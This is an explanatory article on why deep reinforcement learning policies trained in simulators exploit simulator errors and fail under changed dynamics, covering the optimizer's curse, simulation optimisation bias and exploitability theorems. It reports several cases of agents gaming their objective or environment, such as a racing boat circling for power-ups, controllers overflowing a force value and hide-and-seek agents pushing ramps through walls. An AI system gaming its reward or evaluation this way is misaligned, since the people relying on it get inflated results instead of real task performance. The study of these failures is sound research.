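# Why deep reinforcement learning policies exploit their simulator and fail when the dynamics change

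## Training a policy in a simulator

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network determines the behaviour. Robot controllers are often trained in a simulator, a program that computes how a body with given masses, joints and motors would move, partly because learning takes so many trials. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) puts the number of attempts needed to learn a one-legged hopping task from scratch at more than 20,000. Physical robots are slow and wear out, and a half-trained one can hurt somebody.

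Controllers trained in a simulator can score highly there and then fail on the physical robot. They can also fail in the same simulator after someone changes a single number, such as the mass of the torso. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, noted that physical robots had often failed to match what simulated ones could do. There have been successes since, including quadrotors that beat human champions at drone racing, but Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, still rank the problem among the most pressing in the field.

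### States, actions and return

At each time step t, the environment is in a state sₜ, a list of numbers such as joint angles and velocities. The controller uses a rule called the policy, written π, to map its observations to an action aₜ, such as a set of motor torques. The transition function then gives the next state, and the reward function gives a number rₜ that measures how good the step was.

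A simulator's transition function depends on physical numbers that somebody has to fill in. Rajeswaran and colleagues write these simulator parameters as p, so that

sₜ₊₁ ~ Tₚ(sₜ, aₜ)

where "~" means that the next state may involve chance. In their hopping task p holds four numbers: torso mass, ground friction, damping in the foot joint, and armature, a term for joint inertia. Other work adds time delays, which Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, list alongside masses and friction coefficients.

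The return is the total reward over one episode, that is, one attempt from start to finish. Its expected value for a policy π under parameters p is

J(π, p) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E is the average over the random elements (the starting state, the action noise and the transitions). The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Rajeswaran and colleagues train on the discounted sum of rewards but report the undiscounted sum.

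Ordinary training fixes the simulator's parameters at one setting, p₀, and maximises J(π, p₀). The simulator at that setting is called the nominal simulator. The user cares about the policy's return on a different system, the target system, which may be a robot or another simulator, but the objective does not include that return.

### How the policy improves

Policy-gradient methods are a popular family of training algorithms for such tasks. In the hopping experiments by Rajeswaran and colleagues, a network with two hidden layers of 64 units takes in the state and outputs an average torque for each joint. The program adds random noise to those torques, so the same state leads to slightly different actions on different occasions. It runs 240 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, then estimates which actions led to more reward than usual from the state in question, and which to less. This difference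 is the advantage of the action, Aₜ. The program then shifts the network's weights in the direction

average over all steps of ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Aₜ

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Actions that did better than usual become more probable and the others less so. The cycle repeats, 150 to 200 times in these experiments.

The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the policy's probability of each action and the transition function's probability of each next state. Only the policy's probabilities depend on the network's weights, so the transition function drops out when one takes the gradient of the logarithm. The program therefore needs no equations for the physics and only has to be able to run the simulator. This makes the method very general, but it also means that no step of the calculation checks whether an action produced reward through sound physics or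 through an error in the code.

Two refinements appear in many of the experiments on brittle policies. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which caps how far each update may move the policy's action probabilities. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a simpler method with a similar purpose. Its objective removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, say 20 per cent, in one update. Both methods limit only the change from one version of the policy to the next, so hundreds of small updates can still add up to a policy that fits p₀ very closely.

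### The hopper and the half-cheetah

Much of the evidence on brittleness comes from two small tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. In each task, the goal is to move a flat figure to the right in a vertical plane as fast as possible. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* and *Half Cheetah* are the current specifications.

| | Hopper | Half-cheetah |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Body | one leg, four parts | two legs, nine parts |
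| Action | 3 joint torques | 6 joint torques |
| Observation | 11 numbers (12 with horizontal position) | 17 numbers (18 with horizontal position) |
| Reward per step | forward speed, plus 1 for staying upright, minus 0.001 × squared size of the action | forward speed, minus 0.1 × squared size of the action |
| Early end | torso lower than 0.7 m, torso tilted more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), or another state value beyond ±100 | none |
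| Longest episode | 1,000 steps (8 simulated seconds) | 1,000 steps (50 simulated seconds) |

The rule for ending an episode greatly affects how to interpret a return. A hopper that stays up for all 1,000 steps collects 1,000 points for that alone, plus whatever its speed earns. One that falls at step 100 loses everything it would have earned in the remaining 900. Rajeswaran and colleagues treat a return above 2,500 as a rough sign that the hopper moved forward for the whole episode without falling. A standard half-cheetah episode continues whatever position the body ends up in, so a fall doesn't cut off later rewards.

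Some researchers change these rules, so returns from different papers are not always comparable. Rajeswaran and colleagues gave their half-cheetah a bonus of 1 per step for keeping its head up and ended the episode when the head dropped too low, so their version can fail abruptly, as the hopper can.

### Mismatch, brittleness and exploitation

Model mismatch is any difference between the dynamics of the training simulator and those of the target system. Aljalbout and colleagues separate errors in the parameters from errors in the modelling. A parameter such as friction may be wrong because someone measured it badly or because it changed with wear. Most simulators also contain modelling errors, since they treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid, reduce the contact between two surfaces to a few points or springs, and leave out the battery, whose voltage drops under load. If only the parameters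 are wrong, some other value of p would reproduce the target, but there may be no such value if the modelling is wrong.

The same survey distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between the two environments, from the performance gap, the difference between a policy's return in one and its return in the other. A simulator does not have to be exact for a policy to transfer. A slow and careful gait might earn nearly the same return on many kinds of floor, in which case a large reality gap would produce a small performance gap.

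A brittle policy, by contrast, loses much of its return under a small mismatch. Different kinds of mismatch have no common unit of size, and a 10 per cent error in mass may be a much milder change than a 10 per cent error in friction, so calling a policy brittle takes some judgement.

A policy exploits its simulator if it gains return from a feature that the target system lacks. For example, a contact model might let a foot sink slightly into the floor and then push it out with too much energy. A policy that timed its jumps to use that push would reach speeds that are impossible on a real floor.

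A policy can be brittle even if it doesn't exploit any errors in its simulator. Suppose a simulator perfectly matches a delivery robot as it leaves the factory, and training tunes every push of the legs to the robot's exact weight. When the owner straps a parcel to its back, the robot falls over because the policy was fitted too closely to one value of one parameter.

Control theorists have known a rigorous version of this since the 1970s. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator is the optimal controller for a linear system with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost. Its gain margin measures how much the strength of the system's response to commands can change before the controlled system becomes unstable. When the controller can observe the full state, the gain margin is guaranteed to be 6 decibels, or about a factor of two. In 1978 Doyle showed in *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*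 that there is no such guarantee when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements. His counterexample is a system with only two state variables whose optimal regulator has an arbitrarily small gain margin. The regulator is fragile because it was optimised for one exact model, even though the example involves no neural network or simulator bug.

A policy might also exploit a simulator error and still tolerate changes in mass. The jumping trick with the faulty floor might work equally well for a torso mass of 5, 6 or 7. An experimenter who varied only the mass would then judge the policy robust, although it would fail on a real floor. The two problems also need different fixes, since correcting the contact model would remove the trick but would not help the robot with the parcel.

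Authors often conflate these ideas. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, use "reality gap" and "simulator exploitation" as two names for one phenomenon. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a sharper definition for world models, which are simulators of the environment usually fitted to data. A world model is exploitable if one policy is strictly better than another under the model but strictly worse under the true dynamics. This definition is precise but broad. A policy tuned to mass 6 may beat a cautious policy at mass 6 and lose to it at mass 7, so an error in the mass alone is enough to make a simulator exploitable in this sense, even if its physics is otherwise accurate. The distinction is blurry here, though, because a policy tuned to a mass that the robot never had does get some of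 its return from an error.

### The claim of 2016

In a well-known statement of the problem, Rajeswaran and colleagues wrote that policies trained in the usual way are highly optimised for the simulator's specific models but "brittle under model mismatch". They found this unsurprising because deep networks are "remarkably proficient at exploiting any systematic regularities in a simulator".

The first of those sentences reports an observation, and the second explains it. Rajeswaran and colleagues supported the observation by changing a parameter and measuring the return: hoppers trained at a single torso mass became unstable at slightly different masses. To support the explanation, a researcher would have to show that the network matters, for example by training a much simpler policy to the same nominal return and checking whether it loses less. Or they could identify the regularity that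 a policy relies on, remove it from the simulator, and see whether the return collapses. Rajeswaran and colleagues set out to measure the size of the loss and how well their own training method reduces it, so their experiments don't test the explanation.

The mass experiment could not have settled whether the networks had exploited defects in the simulator. Training and testing both took place in MuJoCo, so any quirk of its contact model was present in both, and the hoppers cannot have fallen because such a quirk disappeared. They fell when the torso's mass changed. The word "regularities" covers both a torso that always has mass 6 and a bug in the contact code. The hopper result fits the mild reading well, in which the networks had fitted themselves to a constant. This is the delivery robot's problem and much the same as Doyle's. The result gives little support to the strong reading, in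 which the networks had found and used defects.

The strong reading has older support from evolutionary robotics, where researchers develop controllers by copying the best scorers with random changes. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned of "a near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. Three years later, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this concern in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, using the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. They evolved controllers in simulations with no noise, with the noise they had measured on the robot, and with double that amount. One controller from the noiseless simulation scored well by turning exactly ninety degrees every time, which took it around the arena repeatedly without a collision. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off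 this route and hit things because it could not sense obstacles on one side.

That is exploitation in the narrow sense, because the simulator had a perfect repeatability that the robot lacked. For obstacle avoidance, Jakobi and colleagues scored the match between simulated and real behaviour at 6.2 out of 10 without noise, 8 with the measured noise and 6.8 with double that noise. Each score is an average of five runs judged by eye, so the differences are only suggestive, and the ninety-degree controller is stronger evidence. The evolved networks typically used ten to twelve neurons and the search used no gradients, so this kind of failure does not require deep networks, though they could still make it worse.

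## Why maximising simulated return favours the simulator's errors

A search that simply keeps the highest-scoring controllers, as the one that produced the ninety-degree controller did, favours those that benefit from the simulator's errors, even when the errors lower scores as often as they raise them.

### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose that every policy has a true return of exactly 100 on the target system, and that the simulator adds an error to each policy's return. The errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 10. If someone chooses a policy before seeing any simulated returns, its simulated return is an unbiased estimate of its true return, as likely to be too high as too low. But a search selects the policy with the highest simulated return, which is the one with the largest positive error because all the true returns are equal.

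| Policies searched | Average simulated return of the winner | True return of the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 132 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 149 | 100 |

Searching more policies widens the gap between the winner's simulated and real return without improving the real return, but the gap grows slowly. For N policies, the winner's expected error is at most 10 × √(2 ln N), and going from a thousand policies to a million raises the expected error by only about 16 points.

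Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* that paper, give figures for three options. If the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error on average. If neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the shortfall is 0.54, and the analyst picks the truly best option 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations apart it is 0.07, and the pick is right 98 per cent of the time. (The original paper had put the middle figure at 0.22, because of a mistake in the simulation behind it.)

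The damage depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between policies. Suppose the true returns and the errors are both normally distributed, with standard deviations s and e. Then, on average, a fraction e²/(s² + e²) of the winner's lead in simulated return over the average policy is error. With s = 20 and e = 10, one fifth of the lead is error and four fifths is real improvement. If s falls to 5, four fifths is error. Late training may look more like the second case, because by then the policies being compared are all competent and differ little in true return.

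This calculation assumes that a policy's error is unrelated to its true return, which may be too optimistic. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) reports a hypothesis from Koos and colleagues (2010) that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena that the simulator models poorly. If so, large errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring policies, and error makes up more of the winner's lead than the formula predicts.

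The errors of real policies are correlated, so the numbers in the table are not forecasts for a robot. A small change in the network weights produces nearly the same gait and nearly the same error, so a million updates amount to far fewer than a million independent draws. However, a policy-gradient method can find favourable errors without relying on chance. If the error grows steadily as the weights move in some direction, the gradient includes that increase and the updates push the weights that way.

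### Simulation optimisation bias and the optimality gap

A single simulator is wrong about a given policy in the same way every time, so it is not obvious what the random errors in this argument correspond to. Muratore and colleagues, in their 2019 paper, get the randomness from the simulator parameters. They treat p as a draw from a probability distribution, which expresses uncertainty about the true masses, friction coefficients and delays. A policy's true score is its average return over the whole distribution:

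J(π) = E[J(π, p)]

Nobody can train on infinitely many simulators, so the optimiser works with n draws p₁, …, pₙ and maximises the sample average

Ĵₙ(π) = (1/n) · [J(π, p₁) + … + J(π, pₙ)]

The simulation optimisation bias is the expected amount by which the best sample average exceeds the best true score:

SOB = E[max Ĵₙ(π)] − max J(π)

where both maxima run over all policies. The bias cannot be negative. Jensen's inequality states that the average value of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, and taking a maximum is a convex operation. Hence

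E[max Ĵₙ(π)] ≥ max E[Ĵₙ(π)] = max J(π)

One can also see this without the theorem. Let π\* be the policy with the best true score, J(π\*). For any set of simulators drawn, the highest sample average is at least π\*'s sample average. Over many draws, π\*'s sample average has mean J(π\*), so the mean of the highest sample average is at least J(π\*).

The inequality allows the bias to be zero, although Muratore and colleagues describe it as always positive. The bias is zero when one policy is the best in every simulator in the distribution, so uncertainty about p doesn't affect the choice of policy.

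Adding simulators never increases the expected bias. A policy's average return over n + 1 simulators equals the mean of the n + 1 smaller averages that each leave one simulator out. The optimiser could choose a different policy for each smaller average, but it must choose a single policy for the full average, so the maximum of the full average is no higher in expectation than the maximum of a smaller one. The bias is therefore largest when n = 1, which corresponds to ordinary training if we treat the nominal simulator as a single draw.

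A second quantity, the optimality gap, measures how much true score the user gives up by using a candidate policy π′ instead of the best one:

G(π′) = max J(π) − J(π′)

The bias and the optimality gap measure different harms. The user's disappointment is the trained policy's simulated score minus its true score, which on average equals the bias plus the optimality gap. In the example with 1,000 equally good policies, the bias is 32 and the gap is zero, so the user overestimates the policy but could not have chosen a better one.

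Neither quantity can be computed directly, because both contain the unknown max J(π). One can estimate the gap as max Ĵₙ(π) − Ĵₙ(π′) on a fresh set of n simulators. If the candidate π′ is fixed beforehand, this estimate exceeds the true gap on average by exactly the bias, so it is conservative. SPOTA, the training algorithm in the same paper, uses this estimate to decide when to stop.

### A catapult on Mars or Venus

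Muratore and colleagues illustrate the two quantities with a person in a catapult who is about to be shot straight up. The person is on Venus with probability 0.7 and on Mars otherwise, does not know which, and can set only the extension θ of the spring. The aim is to fly as low as possible. By conservation of energy the height is

h = k(θ − x)² / (2mg)

where m is the mass, here 1 kg, g is gravity, k is the stiffness of the spring and x is its pre-extension. On Mars g = 3.71 m/s², k = 1,000 N/m and x = 0.5 m. On Venus g = 8.87 m/s², k = 3,000 N/m and x = 1.5 m.

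Anyone who knew the planet would set θ = x and not leave the ground. Without that knowledge, the best compromise is θ ≈ 1.25 m, which gives an average height of about 30 m.

Now suppose the person optimises θ in one simulator, which happens to be set to Venus. The optimum is θ = 1.5 m and the simulated height is zero. If the catapult is in fact on Mars, the same setting sends the person up 135 m. A simulator set to Mars leads to θ = 0.5 m, again with a simulated height of zero, and to a flight of 169 m on Venus. Working through the formula for other numbers of simulators, with an optimiser that always finds the exact optimum, gives these averages:

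| Simulators drawn | Simulated height at the chosen θ | True average height at that θ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 m | 64 m |
| 2 | 16 m | 46 m |
| 30 | 29 m | 31 m |
| no limit | 30 m | 30 m |

With one simulator, the bias is 30 m (the simulated height is 0 m and the best attainable is 30 m) and the optimality gap is 34 m. With 30 simulators, both shrink to about 0.9 m. Muratore and colleagues, also with 30 simulators, report a bias of 0.911 m. Their optimality gap is larger, at 4.23 m, mostly because they added random noise to the chosen θ to imitate an imperfect optimiser.

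Each simulator in this example models its own planet exactly, so the bias comes entirely from fitting θ to one value of a constant, as with the delivery robot and its parcel.

### Errors that all the simulators share

The proof relied on the equality E[Ĵₙ(π)] = J(π). The result applies to a robot only if J(π) is the score that matters on that robot, which requires the robot to be one of the systems the distribution covers. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this for a real-world target.

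If a contact model returns too much energy to the foot, drawing a hundred different masses and friction coefficients does not correct it, because all hundred simulators contain the same contact model. In the earlier example, 1,000 policies each had a true return of 100. If each policy's error is independent from one simulator to the next, averaging over 100 simulators cuts the standard deviation of the error from 10 to 1, and the winner's score falls from 132 to 103. If each policy instead has the same error in all 100 simulators, averaging changes nothing and the winner still scores 132. The simulation optimisation bias would then be zero, because every simulator gives a given policy the same return, but the winner's score would still be 32 points above its true return.

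*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) provides evidence on shared errors from outside robotics. It studies cases where researchers fit a model to past data, choose the policy with the best predicted outcome, and then use a model to estimate how good that policy is. One common safeguard is to split the data and fit two models, one for choosing the policy and one for evaluating it. This works if the two models' errors are independent, but not if both are wrong in the same direction.

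A model can be accurate almost everywhere, and maximising its prediction can still lead to the narrow region where it is wrong. Suppose the outcome of a treatment rises in a straight line with the dose t until t = t₀, then drops in a straight line to zero at t = 1, and a researcher models it with a straight line through the origin. If t₀ = 0.99, the line fits almost perfectly, with a typical error under 6 per cent of the highest attainable outcome. But the line keeps rising up to t = 1, so maximising the prediction gives t = 1, where the predicted outcome is 99.5 per cent of the maximum and the true outcome is zero. With unlimited data, a line fitted to a second data set would be identical, so it would have the same error.

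Bastani and colleagues also built a synthetic version of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work. They designed the data so that no assignment could beat a random one. Standard model-based methods still estimated gains of around 60 per cent, similar to the 22 to 75 per cent in published work. The mechanism does not depend on the number of decisions, so it also applies to control, but the size of the effect does not carry over, because these are one-off decisions and a robot makes hundreds in a row.

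The published gains may still be real despite this result. After Bastani and colleagues shared their critique, one of the teams that reported gains produced new estimates that do not depend on a predictive model. Bastani and colleagues say these estimates rigorously establish gains.

### When two sets of dynamics rank policies differently

Dann and colleagues make a stronger claim than any of this supports. They write that a reinforcement learning algorithm will "inevitably discover and exploit the tiniest inaccuracies" in a simulator, and cite earlier work for it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* comes closest to a proof. It drops the probability distribution over simulators and compares just two transition functions, T and T′, say the simulator's and the target's. In symbols, its definition of exploitability requires the set of policies under study to contain two, π and π′, with

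J(π, T) > J(π′, T) and J(π, T′) < J(π′, T′)

The size of the two differences does not matter. The paper sets aside two uninteresting cases. A transition function is trivial if all the policies in the set earn the same return under it, and two transition functions are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order. The paper then looks for any other pair that does not allow exploitation.

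The definition copies one for reward functions in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). That paper studies what happens when a program maximises an imperfect substitute for the true reward, as in the well-known case of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The paper calls a substitute reward hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

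If the set contains all non-stationary policies, meaning those whose rule may change during an episode, every pair of transition functions is exploitable unless it falls under one of the two exceptions. Skalse and colleagues gave the argument for rewards. If the simulator and the target never rank two policies in opposite orders, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. A biased coin tossed at the start of each episode can decide which of these two to run. Under either dynamics, the expected return of this mixture rises linearly with the probability of running the best policy.

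Suppose a third policy earns as much as the 60 per cent mixture in the simulator but only as much as the 40 per cent mixture on the target. The 50 per cent mixture is then worse than this policy in the simulator and better on the target, which contradicts the assumption. So every policy must match the same mixture under both dynamics, and the two rankings are identical.

Trained networks usually apply the same rule at every step. The paper describes such a policy by its action probabilities in each state. The same conclusion holds for any set of these policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy obtained by a sufficiently small change to those probabilities.

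The proof compares the gradients of the return under the two sets of dynamics, which show how small changes to a given policy affect each return. If the gradients do not point the same way, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. Taking a small step in each direction along that change gives the two policies that the definition requires. If the gradients point the same way throughout the open set, the agreement extends to all policies, because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. The two transition functions are then equivalent.

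Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the set of all policies whose return is within any positive ε of the best contains an open set. The same is true of the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, which excludes the hopper and the half-cheetah. It is also hard to apply to neural networks, because changing one weight alters the actions in many states at once. A network with fewer weights than the problem has states therefore cannot make every small policy change separately, and the set of policies it can represent contains no open set. The first half of the proof should still apply to a network's weights wherever the return is differentiable and the two gradients differ in direction.

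Suppose an engineer uses the simulator only to choose among a handful of trained controllers. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite list of policies always has a substitute reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true one, yet never ranks two policies in the opposite order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition to this result, which rules out some degenerate lists. There is no such guarantee for transition functions, and the paper concludes that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets".

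Its counterexample is milder than that phrase suggests. There are two states, each equally likely at the start, and two actions, and the reward is 1 whenever the action suits the state. The list has three policies: one always takes the suitable action, one never does, and one does so in only one of the states. Under any transition function, the first policy ranks top, the second ranks last, and the third falls between them. All transition functions are therefore equivalent, so no pair can be safe but non-equivalent, and even a very inaccurate simulator would rank these policies correctly. When a finite list is safe in general remains an open question.

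The paper also shows that for any pair of policies that a simulator ranks wrongly, a faulty reward function can produce the same wrong ranking under the true dynamics. This function rewards each state and action by how much more often it is visited by the policy that the simulator ranks higher than by the other policy. However, a faulty simulator cannot always reproduce the wrong ranking caused by a faulty reward. If the true reward depends only on the action, the dynamics have no effect on the return of policies that ignore the state, so a faulty simulator cannot reverse the ranking of two such policies, although a faulty reward can.

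### What a wrong ranking means for the trained policy

These theorems establish that the simulator ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but not that training ends at a bad policy. Suppose three policies earn 150, 100 and 99 in the simulator and 148, 90 and 91 on the target. The simulator is exploitable because it reverses the order of the second and third policies, but maximising its return still selects the policy that is best on the target. Skalse and colleagues likewise write that hackability, as they define it, is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

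An example in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows how much the consequences can vary. It has three states, a return of at most 10, and policies that differ only in θ, the probability of taking the first of two actions. Under the true dynamics the return rises with θ all the way from 0 to 1. The paper compares two faulty models, both of them exploitable:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
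| Largest error in the transition probabilities (0 = none, 1 = total) | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Largest reversal, as a margin that holds under both dynamics | 0.66 | 4.35 |
| Values of θ where the model's return slopes the wrong way | about 0 to 0.3 | all |

Maximising return under model B leads to θ = 0, the worst policy under the true dynamics. Under model A, the result depends on where training starts. Gradient steps from θ = 0.5 lead to θ = 1, the best policy under the true dynamics, while steps from θ = 0.1 lead to θ = 0. Model A is less harmful than model B, even though its transition probabilities have the larger error.

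Evidence on how often optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking is limited. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues optimised rewards that had been made imperfect by hand, and reward hacking occurred in five of nine settings. Because these flaws were deliberate, the proportion is a poor guide to how often policies exploit simulators in ordinary use.

A stricter definition would be more useful to a robot's owner. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that a definition of reward hacking needs a threshold for the true reward. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), their condition is met if the policy that is optimal for the substitute earns less true reward than a reference policy. The substitute must also correlate with the true reward to begin with, because there is no reason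 to expect that maximising an unrelated number would increase the true reward.

For a simulator, the natural counterpart is a trained policy that does worse on the target than a controller the owner already had. The policy with the highest simulated return among a million equally good ones does not meet this condition, because it is as good as anything it might replace, even though its simulated return is 49 points too high. The catapult setting from the Venus simulator meets it on Mars, where it produces a flight of 135 m, compared with 75 m for the cautious compromise.

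## Which features of simulators policies have exploited

Policies have increased their simulated return by exploiting perfect repeatability, faulty collision code, motors that respond instantly and mistakes in learned models. Much of the evidence is anecdotal. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 stories chosen from 90 submissions by researchers who evolve programs, robots or simulated creatures. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has 26 more, many from deep reinforcement learning. Both groups looked for surprising cases, so their collections show what can happen but not how often.

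Dharna and colleagues separate flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles in which a separate policy controls each unit, had both. Some teams let damaged enemies recharge their shields because they were rewarded for dealing the same damage again. Others left the area where the benchmark could control them, and StarCraft's built-in AI took over and fought for them. The designers stopped this by changing the code at the boundary. If they had penalised units for leaving, Dharna and colleagues would have classed this as a reward flaw, so their classification depends partly on how a flaw is fixed.

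### Determinism

The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness. In early versions of the Arcade Learning Environment, a program that lets learning algorithms play Atari games, each game starts in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always has the same outcome. An algorithm can therefore score highly by finding one good sequence and repeating it without using the screen images.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested an algorithm called the Brute, which keeps a tree of everything it has tried, follows the best path found so far, and occasionally takes a random action in search of a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

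Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions to prevent memorisation. At every time step, the game repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of executing the new one. A new action therefore takes effect 0.25/0.75 = one third of a frame late on average, or about 6 milliseconds at 60 frames per second. The table compares the Brute with DQN, a deep network that estimates the value of each action from the screen.

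| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost most of its score in every game, while DQN's score hardly changed. Each algorithm was trained from scratch with sticky actions, so the result shows that DQN can learn these games without determinism, but a DQN policy trained on the deterministic version might still have relied on determinism. Machado and colleagues also reproduce more direct evidence from a 2015 comparison by Hausknecht and Stone. Evolved networks that had memorised deterministic games did much worse once the games became slightly random. Networks evolved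 with random disturbances scored lower in the deterministic games but coped better with noise.

Varying only the start of the game is a weaker safeguard. Some researchers begin each game with a random number of idle steps, but the game is deterministic after that, and methods like the Brute still do well. An exploit that needs precise timing can also survive. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved network that found a sequence of moves for finishing the first level of Q\*bert without starting the next. The platforms blinked and the network kept scoring points, which raised the record from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

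Policies can exploit a fixed order of events just as they can exploit a fixed game. In another example from Lehman and colleagues, researchers evolved networks that were supposed to learn during their lifetimes which objects were edible. The best networks had almost no connections and used little of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network only had to do the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward, which stopped working when the researchers randomised the order.

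Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, measured memorisation in standard control tasks. Their simulators varied only by random seed, which set the starting state or the goal position. They trained policies on a few seeds and tested them on 100 others. About ten training seeds were enough to generalise in Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that must swing up, and five were enough for an arm that throws a ball into a box. When the arm had to throw into the correct one of five boxes, and the correct box varied, policies trained on 100 seeds still did worse on new seeds than on the training seeds.

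In a second test, Zhang and colleagues divided the states into regions and multiplied the reward in some of them by random numbers between −1 and 1. Each seed had its own fixed numbers, so learning them for one seed did not help on another. Policies trained on one seed learned the random pattern. Policies trained on 100 seeds could not memorise all the patterns and learned the true task, unless the experimenters randomised every region. These experiments show that networks can memorise when training has little variety. But they varied only the starting states and rewards, not the physics, so they provide little evidence about whether policies also memorise the dynamics.

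### Errors in contact, integration and arithmetic

A physics simulator advances in small time steps. The simplest scheme, Euler's method, assumes that velocities and forces stay constant during a step of length Δt:

new position = position + velocity × Δt

new velocity = velocity + acceleration × Δt

The error grows with the speed of the motion, so fast twitching creates energy that a real system would not gain. For a weight on a frictionless spring that oscillates at angular frequency ω, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)², although the true energy is constant. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a weight that oscillates once a second gains 0.4 per cent in energy per step, and one that oscillates five times a second gains 10 per cent.

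Karl Sims's simulated creatures, which Sims evolved in the 1990s, found this out while learning to swim. Lehman and colleagues describe their trick and several similar ones:

| Fault in the simulator | What the evolved creatures or robots did | After the repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euler's method gained energy in fast motion | Twitched small body parts to swim at impossible speeds | Found realistic ways to move |
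| Certain contacts between two corners of the same body caused an error | Knocked their own parts together and shot into the air | Found realistic ways to move |
| Bodies with fewer cells got longer time steps | Shrank to a few cells, sank into the floor between steps and drifted along on the force that pushed them out | Designers added damping, a minimum size and a new rule for the time step |
| A bug in a game engine let robots climb vertical walls | Wiggled up and over the walls | Walked around the walls |

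Controllers can also exploit errors in a simulator's arithmetic. In 1997 Feldt evolved controllers for the cables that stop aircraft on a carrier. Some braked so violently that the force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. Zero force counted as perfectly gentle braking, so these controllers received a perfect score.

Fixing one flaw in a simulator may not be enough. When William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but gave up the collaboration when the search found another impossible arrangement.

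Most of these examples come from evolutionary search, which could often change the body as well as the controller. Deep reinforcement learning policies have exploited comparable faults in MuJoCo, the physics engine behind the hopper and the half-cheetah. Dharna and colleagues describe experiments by Baker and colleagues (2020) in which two teams learned to play hide-and-seek with movable walls, boxes and ramps. At first the floor was infinite, and the hiders ran away forever with a wall held up behind them. The researchers enclosed the floor and penalised players for leaving it. Later, the hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

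This supports the strong reading of the 2016 claim by Rajeswaran and colleagues, that networks find and use simulator defects. But the hiders existed only in simulation, so their case doesn't measure how much performance drops on a target system.

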